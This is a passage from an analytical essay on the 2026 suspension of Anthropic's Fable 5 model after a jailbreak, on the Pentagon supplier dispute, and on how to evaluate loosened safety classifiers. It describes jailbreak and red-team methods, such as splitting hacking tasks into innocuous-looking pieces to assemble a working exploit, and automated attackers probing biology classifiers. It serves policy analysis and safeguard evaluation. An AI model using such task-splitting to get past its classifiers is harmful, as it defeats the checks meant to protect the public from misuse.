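The order was an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Anthropic needed a licence before it could give any foreign person access to either model, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). American export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order applied to foreigners in the United States as well as abroad, including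 Anthropic's own foreign employees.

Blocking internet addresses outside the United States would not have stopped the engineer in Seattle. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately, so the company disabled both models for all customers. According to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*, the department had also threatened criminal charges. That threat gave Anthropic a strong reason not to risk partial compliance.

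The two models came back in stages:

| Date in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Everyone | Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Approved US organisations |
| 1 July | Everyone | Approved US organisations, with more to follow |

*Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access to Mythos on 26 June. Mythos, the less restricted model, returned first because the government knew who would be using it. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cybersecurity News, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ended the licence requirement for both models on 30 June. Fable returned the next day.

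### The new classifier and the promises to the government

While Fable was offline, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. That figure is weak evidence of how well it blocks other jailbreaks. Even with a miss rate of 1 percent, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

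The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more. The company maintained that the technique had only ever unlocked routine defensive work within the safety margin. By its own account, it made the safeguards stricter without evidence that they had been too loose. Government pressure can also distort safety constraints, by tightening them rather than loosening them as customer pressure does.

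Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

- It will give officials early access to leading models and their safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release.
- It will tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint security research.
- It will work with the government and other developers towards a voluntary industry standard.

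None of these commitments gives officials a formal veto or sets a score that a model must reach, but officials may have more power in practice. An administration official told Axios that any model as capable as Mythos would need to go through the government before release, and another person called the result a "de-facto licensing regime".

Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others are also drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would rate how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. A shared scale would have given the two sides in the June dispute specific points to argue about, though it would not have settled their disagreement over how serious the technique was.

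### Whether the order was justified

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that officials had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports this account and officials' claim that the order was a last resort. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that a source close to Anthropic denied the company had refused to resolve the problem. Either way, Fable was still online when the 90 minutes ran out.

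The government had a reasonable basis for concern. Fable has the same abilities as Mythos, and the classifiers are a large part of what keeps the public from using those abilities. Anthropic had warned that they could cause serious damage without safeguards. When someone finds a gap in the classifiers, nobody knows at first how far it extends, and leaving the model online while people investigate carries some risk.

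Officials also suspected that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, according to a Semafor report that Nolan cites. Semafor could not establish what evidence the officials had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos with the company.

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was narrow and minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the flaws it had seen were simple, already known, and within the ability of other public models to find. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, said the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask.

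Anthropic's first description was a little too mild. On 30 June the company added that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. But it reported that researchers from the Commerce Department's testing centre considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, it counts against the department's decision to shut the model off.

The company also argued that if withdrawing a model over one narrow jailbreak became the general rule, no developer could release anything, because no one can prevent all jailbreaks. This is a good argument against treating any jailbreak as grounds for a recall, but a weaker one against pausing a model for a few days while experts work out how serious a particular jailbreak is.

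The order's legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown notes that in 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Commerce Department advised that using software remotely does not count as an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department may not already have had that power. Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

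On the public evidence, the jailbreak justified an investigation and a fix, but not cutting off every customer. Anthropic could probably have reduced the risk within days by widening the safety margin further and accepting more false positives until the new classifier was ready. The government may have had evidence that would change this judgment, but it didn't publish any. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* urged the Commerce Department to explain what the threat was and what would remove it.

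### What customers lost and what rivals gained

Sessions in progress failed and new requests went to a weaker model, according to The State of AI. Anthropic's other models kept working, so most customers could continue with Opus 4.8. Customers also had only three days to start relying on Fable, and subscribers had been using it at no extra cost in a promotion due to end on 22 June.

Security teams had more to lose. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) quotes Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cybersecurity official, who said defenders had limited time to prepare before attackers made full use of such models. More than a hundred technology and security executives asked the government to lift the order. Their concern is plausible, but nobody has published a count of the flaws that went unfixed because of the outage.

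There is little sign that competitors gained customers. Ramp's monthly spending data give the share of American businesses that paid each company:

| Company | May 2026 | June 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 41.0% | 42.4% | 43.5% |
| OpenAI | 39.6% | 39.5% | 39.7% |

The June figures come from Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, and the May figures are calculated from the monthly changes it reports. These figures would miss a good deal of switching, because a company that moved its programmers to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for two weeks but kept paying for Claude would still count as an Anthropic customer.

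Fable was also a small part of Anthropic's business. In the month after its return, it accounted for 6 percent of the text that businesses paid to process with Anthropic's models and 11.4 percent of their spending on those models, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*. Ramp attributes the low use to Fable's high price. Even if every Fable user had gone to a competitor in June, the effect on Anthropic's total sales would probably have been modest.

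OpenAI could not take full advantage of the outage either. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a short list of government-approved partners. OpenAI's revenue jumped after the wider launch in July, but Fable was back on sale by then.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter. That quarter began on the day Fable returned, so sales lost during the outage can't directly explain the slowdown. Customers might still have become warier of depending on Anthropic. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), the company told investors that similar government orders could follow and damage its reputation.

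### Recalling a hosted model

Anthropic could withdraw Fable within five hours of receiving the order because the model ran only on computers that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled. Downloaded copies of an open-weight model would have kept working.

Shutting a model down completely doesn't undo what people have already done with it. If an attacker had used Fable to find a flaw on 10 June, they would still have known about it on 13 June. The unpopular rule on keeping data for 30 days was useful because Anthropic could search earlier requests for signs of misuse after it had switched the model off.

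The recall was also about as easy for customers as a recall could be, because few had rebuilt their work around a three-day-old model and Opus 4.8 was already answering the requests that Fable's classifiers blocked. If a company had been running Fable-based agents for a year, it would have had to retest them on a weaker model, and some of the agents might no longer have worked.

Carrying out the recall was easier than deciding on it or ending it. Anthropic thought the jailbreak was minor and kept Fable online until the government forced it to act. Fortune (2026) reported that officials then told the company the restrictions would end once it had addressed their security concerns. There was no published test for meeting that condition, so customers could not tell how long they would be without the model.

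## The argument that a capability is available elsewhere

Anthropic objected to the order against Fable 5 partly because other companies' models could find the same software flaws. Developers can use the same reasoning to defend looser safeguards:

1. Other suppliers already offer the capability.
2. People who can't get it from us will get it from them.
3. Our safeguard therefore prevents little harm.
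4. The safeguard has costs, such as blocking harmless requests.
5. We should therefore loosen it.

This argument is often correct. A chatbot that won't say which garden plants are poisonous protects nobody, because gardening books list them, and it frustrates parents who want to dig them up.

The argument depends on marginal risk, the risk a product adds beyond that posed by other available tools. If 40 attacks a year would succeed without a product and 42 succeed with it, its marginal risk is two attacks a year, even if the attackers used it in 30 of the 42. Good evidence that a product adds almost no risk can justify recalibrating its safety constraints. But the developer has to measure the added risk and can't infer that it is small just because a rival sells something similar.

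### What the tests after the Fable 5 order showed

After the order, Anthropic gave other models the tasks from Amazon's report. It found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws as Fable. These models included Anthropic's own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, which comes from a Chinese family of open-weight models. Every model Anthropic tested could also reproduce Fable's one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. The company named eight models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025.

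According to Anthropic, the other models could find those flaws without a jailbreak. An attacker therefore had little reason to bypass Fable's classifiers, and the jailbreak's marginal risk for those flaws was close to zero.

The results are less informative about how easily and reliably the weaker models did it, because Anthropic reported what each model could do, not how often it succeeded. Suppose a strong model finds a certain kind of flaw in 80 percent of attempts and a weak one in 5 percent. In 60 attempts, the weak model has a 95 percent chance of finding the flaw at least once, so a tester could truthfully report that both models can find it. But if an attacker scans 1,000 programs once each, and each contains one such flaw, the strong model would find about 800 flaws and the weak one about 50.

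The task was also easier for the weaker models if the testers told them where to look. Someone who knows that a file contains a flaw can direct a model to that file, while an attacker may have to search millions of lines of code. Anthropic did not say how much help it gave the models.

These tests also could not show what else the jailbreak might have unlocked. It would have been more dangerous if it also worked on harder targets, where Fable was better than other models. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities, but it was defending its best product, so an independent replication with published success rates would be stronger evidence. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks accounts for part of this problem by scoring ease of use separately from new ability, since a tool can add risk just by making an old attack easier.

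### How long a capability stays scarce

When a leading model comes out, it may have abilities that no other public model has. Some months later, anyone may be able to download a model that matches it. Several researchers tried to measure this delay in 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found, for each open-weight model, the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model had reached the same score on a general index of ability. *Open-weight models*, from the research group Epoch AI, gives estimates for general ability and for cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports tests of hacking skills.

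| Estimate, 2026 | Ability | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | General, average since January | 4 months |
| AISI, mid-year | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December | General, best open-weight model | 93 days |
| Raschka, December | General, best American open-weight model | 177 days |

Raschka's figure of 93 days is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was only 64 days behind when its developer released the weights on 4 November. The gap grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. On this index, an open-weight model overtook Fable 5 within 148 days of Fable's launch.

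A general index can be misleading about a particular danger, and most estimates of the delay in cybersecurity are longer. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the delay at 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune their models to public tests, deliberately or not, so the private results may be more accurate.

A safeguard on a leading model therefore delays wider access to a capability, and its value depends on what people do in the meantime. Suppose defenders have early access to the unrestricted model, widely used software contains 100 serious flaws, and the defenders fix 12 a month. If attackers get an equally good model after three months, 64 flaws will still be open. If it takes them six months, 28 will be. If the developer removes the safeguard on the first day because the capability will soon be available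 everywhere, all 100 will be open.

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that such limits no longer served a purpose, but that conclusion was premature. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model that month, matched closed models from November 2025 and February 2026. Those models came out before Mythos Preview, which brought one of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI also warned that it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would repeat that jump.

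In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. A safeguard that stops a hosted model from doing this now protects much less than it would have a year earlier. A developer could reasonably loosen it after checking that the open-weight model does the job about as well and as cheaply. AISI found that open-weight models were often cheaper than the closed models they matched.

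Users can strip the refusals from an open-weight model, as the start-up Abliteration does, and some models rarely refuse even without modification. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a test by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or risky biology tasks.

### Whether people go elsewhere

Even when a capability is available elsewhere, some people who want it may not seek it out. *The British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (Clarke and Mayhew, 1988) describes a well-known example from outside AI, in which suicides in England and Wales fell by about a third between 1963 and 1975 as suppliers removed the poison from household gas. Other methods remained available, but many people evidently did not turn to them. A chatbot's safeguards on self-harm may likewise protect a person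 in crisis even if a chatbot with weaker safeguards is easy to reach.

A professional criminal who is refused is more likely to keep looking, and may end up using a model that is worse for the public. AISI points out that the developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw the model, but nobody can do any of this with a downloaded copy. This is a reasonable argument for answering borderline requests on a monitored service. It is weaker for clearly dangerous requests, because the developer can refuse them and still investigate the account that sent them.

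### The Pentagon's search for another supplier

The argument should work especially well for the US military, which has money, knows what it wants and can approach any supplier. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions on military use and permit "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

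By Anthropic's own account, Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, so it had not met the trust criterion for that use. Anthropic objected to surveillance partly because existing law had not been written with AI in mind, a problem that improving Claude would not solve. Both bans were contract terms that Anthropic could not enforce technically, and it could not see how the military used its model.

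At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from". Three days later President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. By 1 May the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and xAI's owner, SpaceX. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Warren (2026) wrote that the Pentagon had disclosed little about these contracts except that they allow all "lawful operational use".

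The Pentagon's conduct suggests that the alternatives could not fully replace Claude. Claude was at first the only AI model on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to a New York Times report carried by the Miami Herald. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and threatened to use an emergency law to compel Anthropic to supply it without the restrictions. The Pentagon also gave itself six months to phase Claude out. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, one of his deputies wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

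### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) publishes parts of the contract, using the Pentagon's new name. OpenAI says it has the same two red lines as Anthropic, plus a third against high-stakes automated decisions. The published wording is less absolute:

| Use | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | The system may not independently direct such weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
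| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data the Pentagon buys |
| Other military uses | Most restrictions dropped | All lawful purposes |

The contract's limit on weapons depends on what law and policy require. Warren notes that no law forbids the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon's policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which leaves room for interpretation. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood when it signed, so a later change would not loosen the limit.

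OpenAI relies more on how it supplies the model. It runs the model in the cloud rather than on devices in the field, keeps control of its own safeguards, and involves staff with security clearance. In its view, a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device. That is plausible for a drone that must work without a radio link, but less so for a weapon that stays connected to a data centre.

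The surveillance terms became stricter after the deal. The Intercept (2026) reports that Altman announced additions following widespread criticism. The new wording of 2 March covers commercially acquired data. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. But the ban still applies only to "intentional" surveillance, and Warren asked whether the contracts allow the military to collect Americans' data incidentally.

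The Pentagon found another supplier almost at once, but the public record does not establish that it obtained either of the uses Anthropic had refused. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* notes that observers suspected OpenAI's safeguards were weaker, since Hegseth had been unwilling to concede the same points to Anthropic. Only the full contracts could show whether the suspicion was correct. Even though the Pentagon went elsewhere, Anthropic's refusal may have made OpenAI's terms stricter than they would otherwise have been, by drawing public attention to both uses.

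### How the courts have ruled

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, and the company challenged each designation in a separate court. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one designation, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

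A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority found that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing tasks the contract allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed similar rulings before.

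Even Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes. Her ruling protects a developer from punishment for defending its limits in public, but not from losing the contract to a company with looser limits.

### When each firm points to the others

The argument can become circular when several firms use it. Suppose that only companies A, B and C supply models that could help with a certain kind of attack. If all three block requests for that help, 10 attacks a year succeed. If even one of them answers, attackers find that company and 60 attacks succeed.

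Company A loosens its safeguard to win customers, which adds 50 attacks a year. B then correctly finds that its own marginal risk is zero, because attackers can already use A, so it loosens too, and C does the same. When critics ask A to restore its safeguard, A can now reply that this would prevent nothing, since attackers would move to B or C. Each company's marginal risk is zero when measured against the other two, but together they are responsible for 50 attacks a year.

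The same thing can happen without a reckless company moving first. If each of the three companies expects the other two to loosen their safeguards soon, each has a reason to loosen its own now, and all three predictions come true. OpenAI's clause on adjusting its safeguards to rivals' conduct limits this because it requires OpenAI to stay more protective than they are, but most versions of the argument have no such limit.

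A better test is to count the attacks that would succeed if every company relying on the argument restored its safeguard. In the example, 10 would succeed, so the capability is available elsewhere only because the companies keep citing one another. If a good enough open-weight model were already in circulation, 60 would succeed whatever the companies did, and each could fairly say that its safeguard no longer helped.

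The Pentagon dispute partly fit this pattern. Hegseth could point to other vendors because they had not insisted on Anthropic's terms. Warren cites a report that officials hoped the later deals would push Anthropic to give way. OpenAI says it asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to every AI company. Common limits would make it harder to play suppliers off against each other, provided the limits were strict enough to matter.

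### If I don't, someone else will

Philosophers have long debated whether a person may do something harmful because the harm would happen anyway. In the best-known example from Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), 100 armed bandits raid a village where 100 people are each about to eat a bowl of 100 beans. If each bandit takes one villager's bowl, each has harmed someone. If each instead takes a single bean from every bowl, the villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit has made a noticeable difference to any one villager. Glover thought it absurd that spreading the harm this way should excuse the bandits, and argued that tiny harms count in proportion to their size.

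This answers a company that says its own contribution is too small to matter, but not one whose contribution is exactly zero. Derek Parfit dealt with that case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway, but it would be strange to conclude that neither did anything wrong. Parfit's solution is that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. The people responsible are the smallest group who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. In the three-company example, that group is A, B and C, so none can use the other two as an excuse.

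Parfit's solution still judges acts by their results, but it counts the results of what the group does together. Another view separates causing harm from failing to prevent it. A company has helped cause an attack if its model writes the code, but has only failed to prevent the attack if its model refuses and the attacker uses another. People who think that causing harm is worse can hold that a company should refuse even when its refusal saves nobody. Someone who judges acts only by their results would reply that such a refusal just keeps the company uninvolved, while blocking requests from honest users.

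Anthropic has reasoned both ways. It told the Pentagon that it could not in good conscience remove the last two limits, but repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier, so it was refusing to take part in those uses rather than trying to prevent them. Three days before Hegseth announced the designation, Anthropic gave up its unconditional pledge to pause, largely because less careful companies would carry on if it paused.

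## Telling a justified loosening from one made under pressure

A developer that loosens a safeguard after complaints may be correcting a mistake or giving in to pressure. If the safeguard is a classifier, an evaluator can tell which by checking whether it misses more harmful content after the change.

### Two ways to cut false positives

A classifier gives each query a score for how dangerous it looks, and the developer chooses the score above which it blocks. Suppose a chatbot receives a million biology queries, 100 of them harmful. Its classifier wrongly blocks 100,000 harmless queries and misses 2 harmful ones. After complaints, the developer cuts the false positives by 85 percent. It could do so by making the classifier less sensitive or by building a better one (all numbers invented):

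| Classifier | False positives | Misses | All blocked queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100,000 | 2 | 100,098 |
| Original, made less sensitive | 15,000 | 12 | 15,088 |
| Better classifier | 15,000 | 2 | 15,098 |

Making the classifier less sensitive means raising the score at which it blocks, which lets through any queries, harmless or harmful, that scored just above the old cut-off. The rise from 2 misses to 12 is what one would expect if the scores of harmless and harmful queries formed two bell curves of equal width, with averages 3.3 standard deviations apart. To let through as many harmless queries while keeping the misses at 2, the developer needs a classifier that separates the averages by 4.2 standard deviations. Changing the cut-off takes minutes, but building that classifier requires clearer rules or better training examples.

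To tell the two results apart, the developer has to run known harmful queries through the old and new classifiers and compare the misses. Counting blocked queries won't work, because harmful queries are so rare that the total falls by 84.9 percent in both cases. A test with only about 100 harmful queries would have roughly an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 2 to 12 percent.

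A developer can also cut false positives by narrowing its definition of harm. If it decides that questions about growing a certain bacterium are acceptable, the classifier stops blocking them and nobody counts them as misses. This can be an improvement, because the old definition may have been too broad. But a miss rate measured only under the new definition would hide the change. The developer should also report how many queries it used to consider harmful now get an answer.

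### The update to Fable 5's biology safeguards

Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) judged that the model fell short of the threshold for helping to create novel biological weapons, but called this a "much less clear" judgment than for earlier models. One reason was an exercise in which teams of biologists and AI specialists used the model to plan how to protect crops from an engineered pathogen. Two of the three teams of general biologists outperformed all three teams that included plant disease specialists. Graders estimated that the teams' 16 hours of work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Six teams are a small sample, but a model that can make up for missing expertise in protecting crops might also do so for someone building a weapon.

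*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) says that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model's general release by weeks or months. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes the excessive blocking as a running joke, with one person saying that Fable still refused to explain how babies are made. Some users reported that harmless requests had stopped their sessions partway through a task.

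In August, Anthropic announced that it had cut biology-related fallbacks, where a weaker model answers instead of Fable, by about 85 percent in its testing. It had spent several weeks rewriting the rules for what the classifier should block, describing harmless uses in detail, and had asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then used those rules to produce new training data and retrained the classifier. Fable now answers far more questions about symptoms, lab results and textbook biology. Requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so professional biologists can't yet use Fable for much of their research.

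### What the missing number leaves open

Anthropic published no miss rate for the classifier before or after the update. It wrote only that it had verified the new version "would still generally trigger" on harmful content and dual-use research, which could mean 99 percent of the time or 80 percent.

Even so, nearly all of the newly answered queries were probably harmless, because harmful ones are rare and the original classifier had blocked almost everything. Anthropic also rewrote rules, which is the kind of work that produces a better classifier. If it had only wanted fewer complaints, it could have just changed the cut-off.

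But Anthropic also narrowed the classifier's safety margin for biology. In June it had explained that widening the margin for cybersecurity meant missing fewer harmful requests. By the same reasoning, a narrower margin means missing more of them, unless the new classifier is good enough to compensate. Outsiders can't tell whether it is without knowing its miss rate.

A harmful query that gets past Fable's broad biology classifier may still be stopped, because Anthropic added that classifier to older ones that block help with chemical and biological weapons. The update therefore looks more like recalibration than a concession to pressure, though Anthropic has shown the benefit to users much better than it has shown that the risk stayed the same.

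A month later, Anthropic showed that it could publish evidence on both kinds of error. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, Fable 5's successor, reports that the cybersecurity classifiers caught essentially all the harmful examples in a test while blocking defensive work less often than Fable 5's had. In an outside test, Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful information from only 2 of 200 harmful or dual-use queries. The card lists no matching test of the biology classifier. Fable 5.1 has the same biology safeguards as Fable 5, so the 85 percent cut in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) is probably the August improvement counted again.

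A test can report a low miss rate and still overlook some attacks. Testers from Trajectory Labs split hacking tasks into pieces that each looked educational or defensive, and Fable 5.1 answered them. In four sessions they obtained a working exploit with the help of a weaker model, which usually assembled the pieces. A test that scores one query at a time would record no misses in such a session, because Anthropic's rules allow each piece.

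### Six questions about a loosening

The same problems arise with other safeguards, and six questions help to detect them:

1. Did the developer state its criterion beforehand?
2. Did the evidence change, or only the criterion?
3. Does the developer report misses as well as false positives?
4. Did anyone independent check?
5. Does evidence tighten the developer's rules as readily as it loosens them?
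6. What result would make the developer reverse the change?

A criterion stated beforehand stops a developer from testing until it gets the result it wants. If an unsafe classifier has a 5 percent chance of passing a test by luck, and the developer makes small changes between attempts, the chance of at least one pass in ten attempts is about 40 percent. Anthropic stated a condition for extending its biology limits in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals. In February it promised to extend its protections to a wider set of uses once its models could significantly help expert-backed teams build weapons far deadlier than COVID-19, and in June it did roughly that. For loosening the limits again, it had stated only an intention. At Fable's launch, Anthropic wrote that the safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal" and that it aimed to reduce false positives, but it did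 not say how many misses it would accept.

The question about evidence separates learning that a risk is smaller from deciding to tolerate more of it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic changed its threshold for novel weapons from AI that could "significantly help" dangerous people to AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may provide significant help but says they don't meet the new threshold. A model could therefore have crossed the old threshold and fall short of the new one without becoming any safer, though in this case Anthropic added the broad biology classifier anyway. Anthropic's rewritten pledge to pause similarly changed what the company had promised without changing what its models could do. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz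 (2026) accepts that companies must be able to relax rules on good evidence, since otherwise they could never risk adopting strict ones. But he wants a much higher bar when a company changes a rule because of a pending event.

Developers need to report misses because customers won't. Catching misuse after the fact is a poor substitute for measuring it. Anthropic (2026) described operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, some involving biology. Only one case involved Fable or a Mythos-class model. That is encouraging, but Fable had been available for only about two of those months, and the count excludes any misuse that both the classifiers and the investigators missed.

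Independent checks matter because a developer can be wrong about its own safeguards for a long time. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers did not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms for eleven months. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging, and without logs nobody could see the gap. Anthropic later searched the transcripts, found no clearly concerning misuse and disclosed the failure itself. It also concluded that similar problems it didn't know about were now more likely.

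For the August update, outside experts commented on the new rules, but Anthropic reported no outside test of the retrained classifier. A thorough check requires more access than the public has. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined a different part of Anthropic's work. Its reviewers saw a draft of an internal review and five passages that were not in the public report, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of their questions.

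A developer that follows the evidence should sometimes find that its safeguards are too loose. Anthropic does fairly well by this standard. After discovering the gap in its contractor traffic, it raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". For Fable 5.1, it let all users search source code for security flaws, but kept a wider cybersecurity margin than on its Opus 5 model because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking. But counting changes in each direction would be misleading, because Anthropic had deliberately made Fable's first safeguards too strict, so even a careful company would mostly have loosened them afterwards.

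The developer should decide what result would make it reverse the change before customers depend on it, because afterwards it will be tempted to explain away failures. For instance, it could promise to restore the old classifier if the new one misses more than 3 percent of a fixed set of harmful queries. Anthropic has part of such a rule for cybersecurity. It promised in June to start deploying protections as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak of the most severe kind, and created a team to monitor reports around the clock. But in its August announcement, Anthropic named no result that would lead it to restore the stricter biology classifier.

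Few changes need good answers to all six questions. Where a miss could be catastrophic, the figures on misses matter most, because a company can state its criterion early, hire outside experts and promise a rollback, yet still measure only the errors that annoy its customers.

### Hard cases

Complaints can reveal a real error, but the developer still has to find out which fix is safe. A user who can't get an explanation of how babies are made has found a false positive, and the developer doesn't need a study to confirm it. Users were also right that Bing Chat's five-turn limit cut off useful work, but their complaints weren't evidence of how the chatbot would behave after ten turns.

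A company that gathers good evidence only because customers complained is harder to judge. Each test is as informative as if the company had run it out of curiosity, but the complaints bias which tests it runs. Suppose it has 20 safeguards, ten too strict and ten too loose. Customers complain about the strict ones, so the company tests those carefully and loosens all ten. Someone who examined the changes one at a time would find each one justified, yet every remaining error leaves a safeguard too loose. The question about tightening can expose this pattern, and the company can avoid it by regularly testing safeguards that nobody has complained about.

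Anthropic's October roadmap update describes an automated attacker that could make this easier. The company compared it with the people it pays to find weaknesses in its biological weapons classifiers. Across eight questions and three generations of classifiers, the automated attacker did better than the best human submission in 23 of 24 comparisons and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the human contests lasted weeks or months. A developer could run such an attack before every loosening, whether or not anyone had complained. Anthropic did not publish how far the attacks got against each generation, which would have helped show whether the classifiers were becoming easier or harder to break.

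A company can also make the right decision for a bad reason. It might loosen a medical classifier solely to win a hospital contract, after a test with a pass mark set months earlier has shown that misses did not rise. The loosening is justified because the evidence met the trust criterion. A rival that makes the same change out of sincere concern for patients, but without a test, loosens its classifier prematurely, even if it gets lucky and a later test gives a good result.

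### Why motive is weak evidence

Good and bad motives often lead to the same decision. Anthropic says it wants to get Fable's abilities to as many users as possible, as quickly as possible, which a company would want whether it cared only about patients or only about sales. Anthropic did face commercial pressure. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its interventions. But even before the complaints, Anthropic had planned to refine the safeguards. The complaints may have affected how soon it acted or how far it went, but its announcements don't show whether they did.

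A company's employees may also support the same decision for different reasons, and outsiders usually see only the reason the company published. Outsiders can learn more from internal emails, but these usually come out through leaks and lawsuits, long after customers have started using the looser product.

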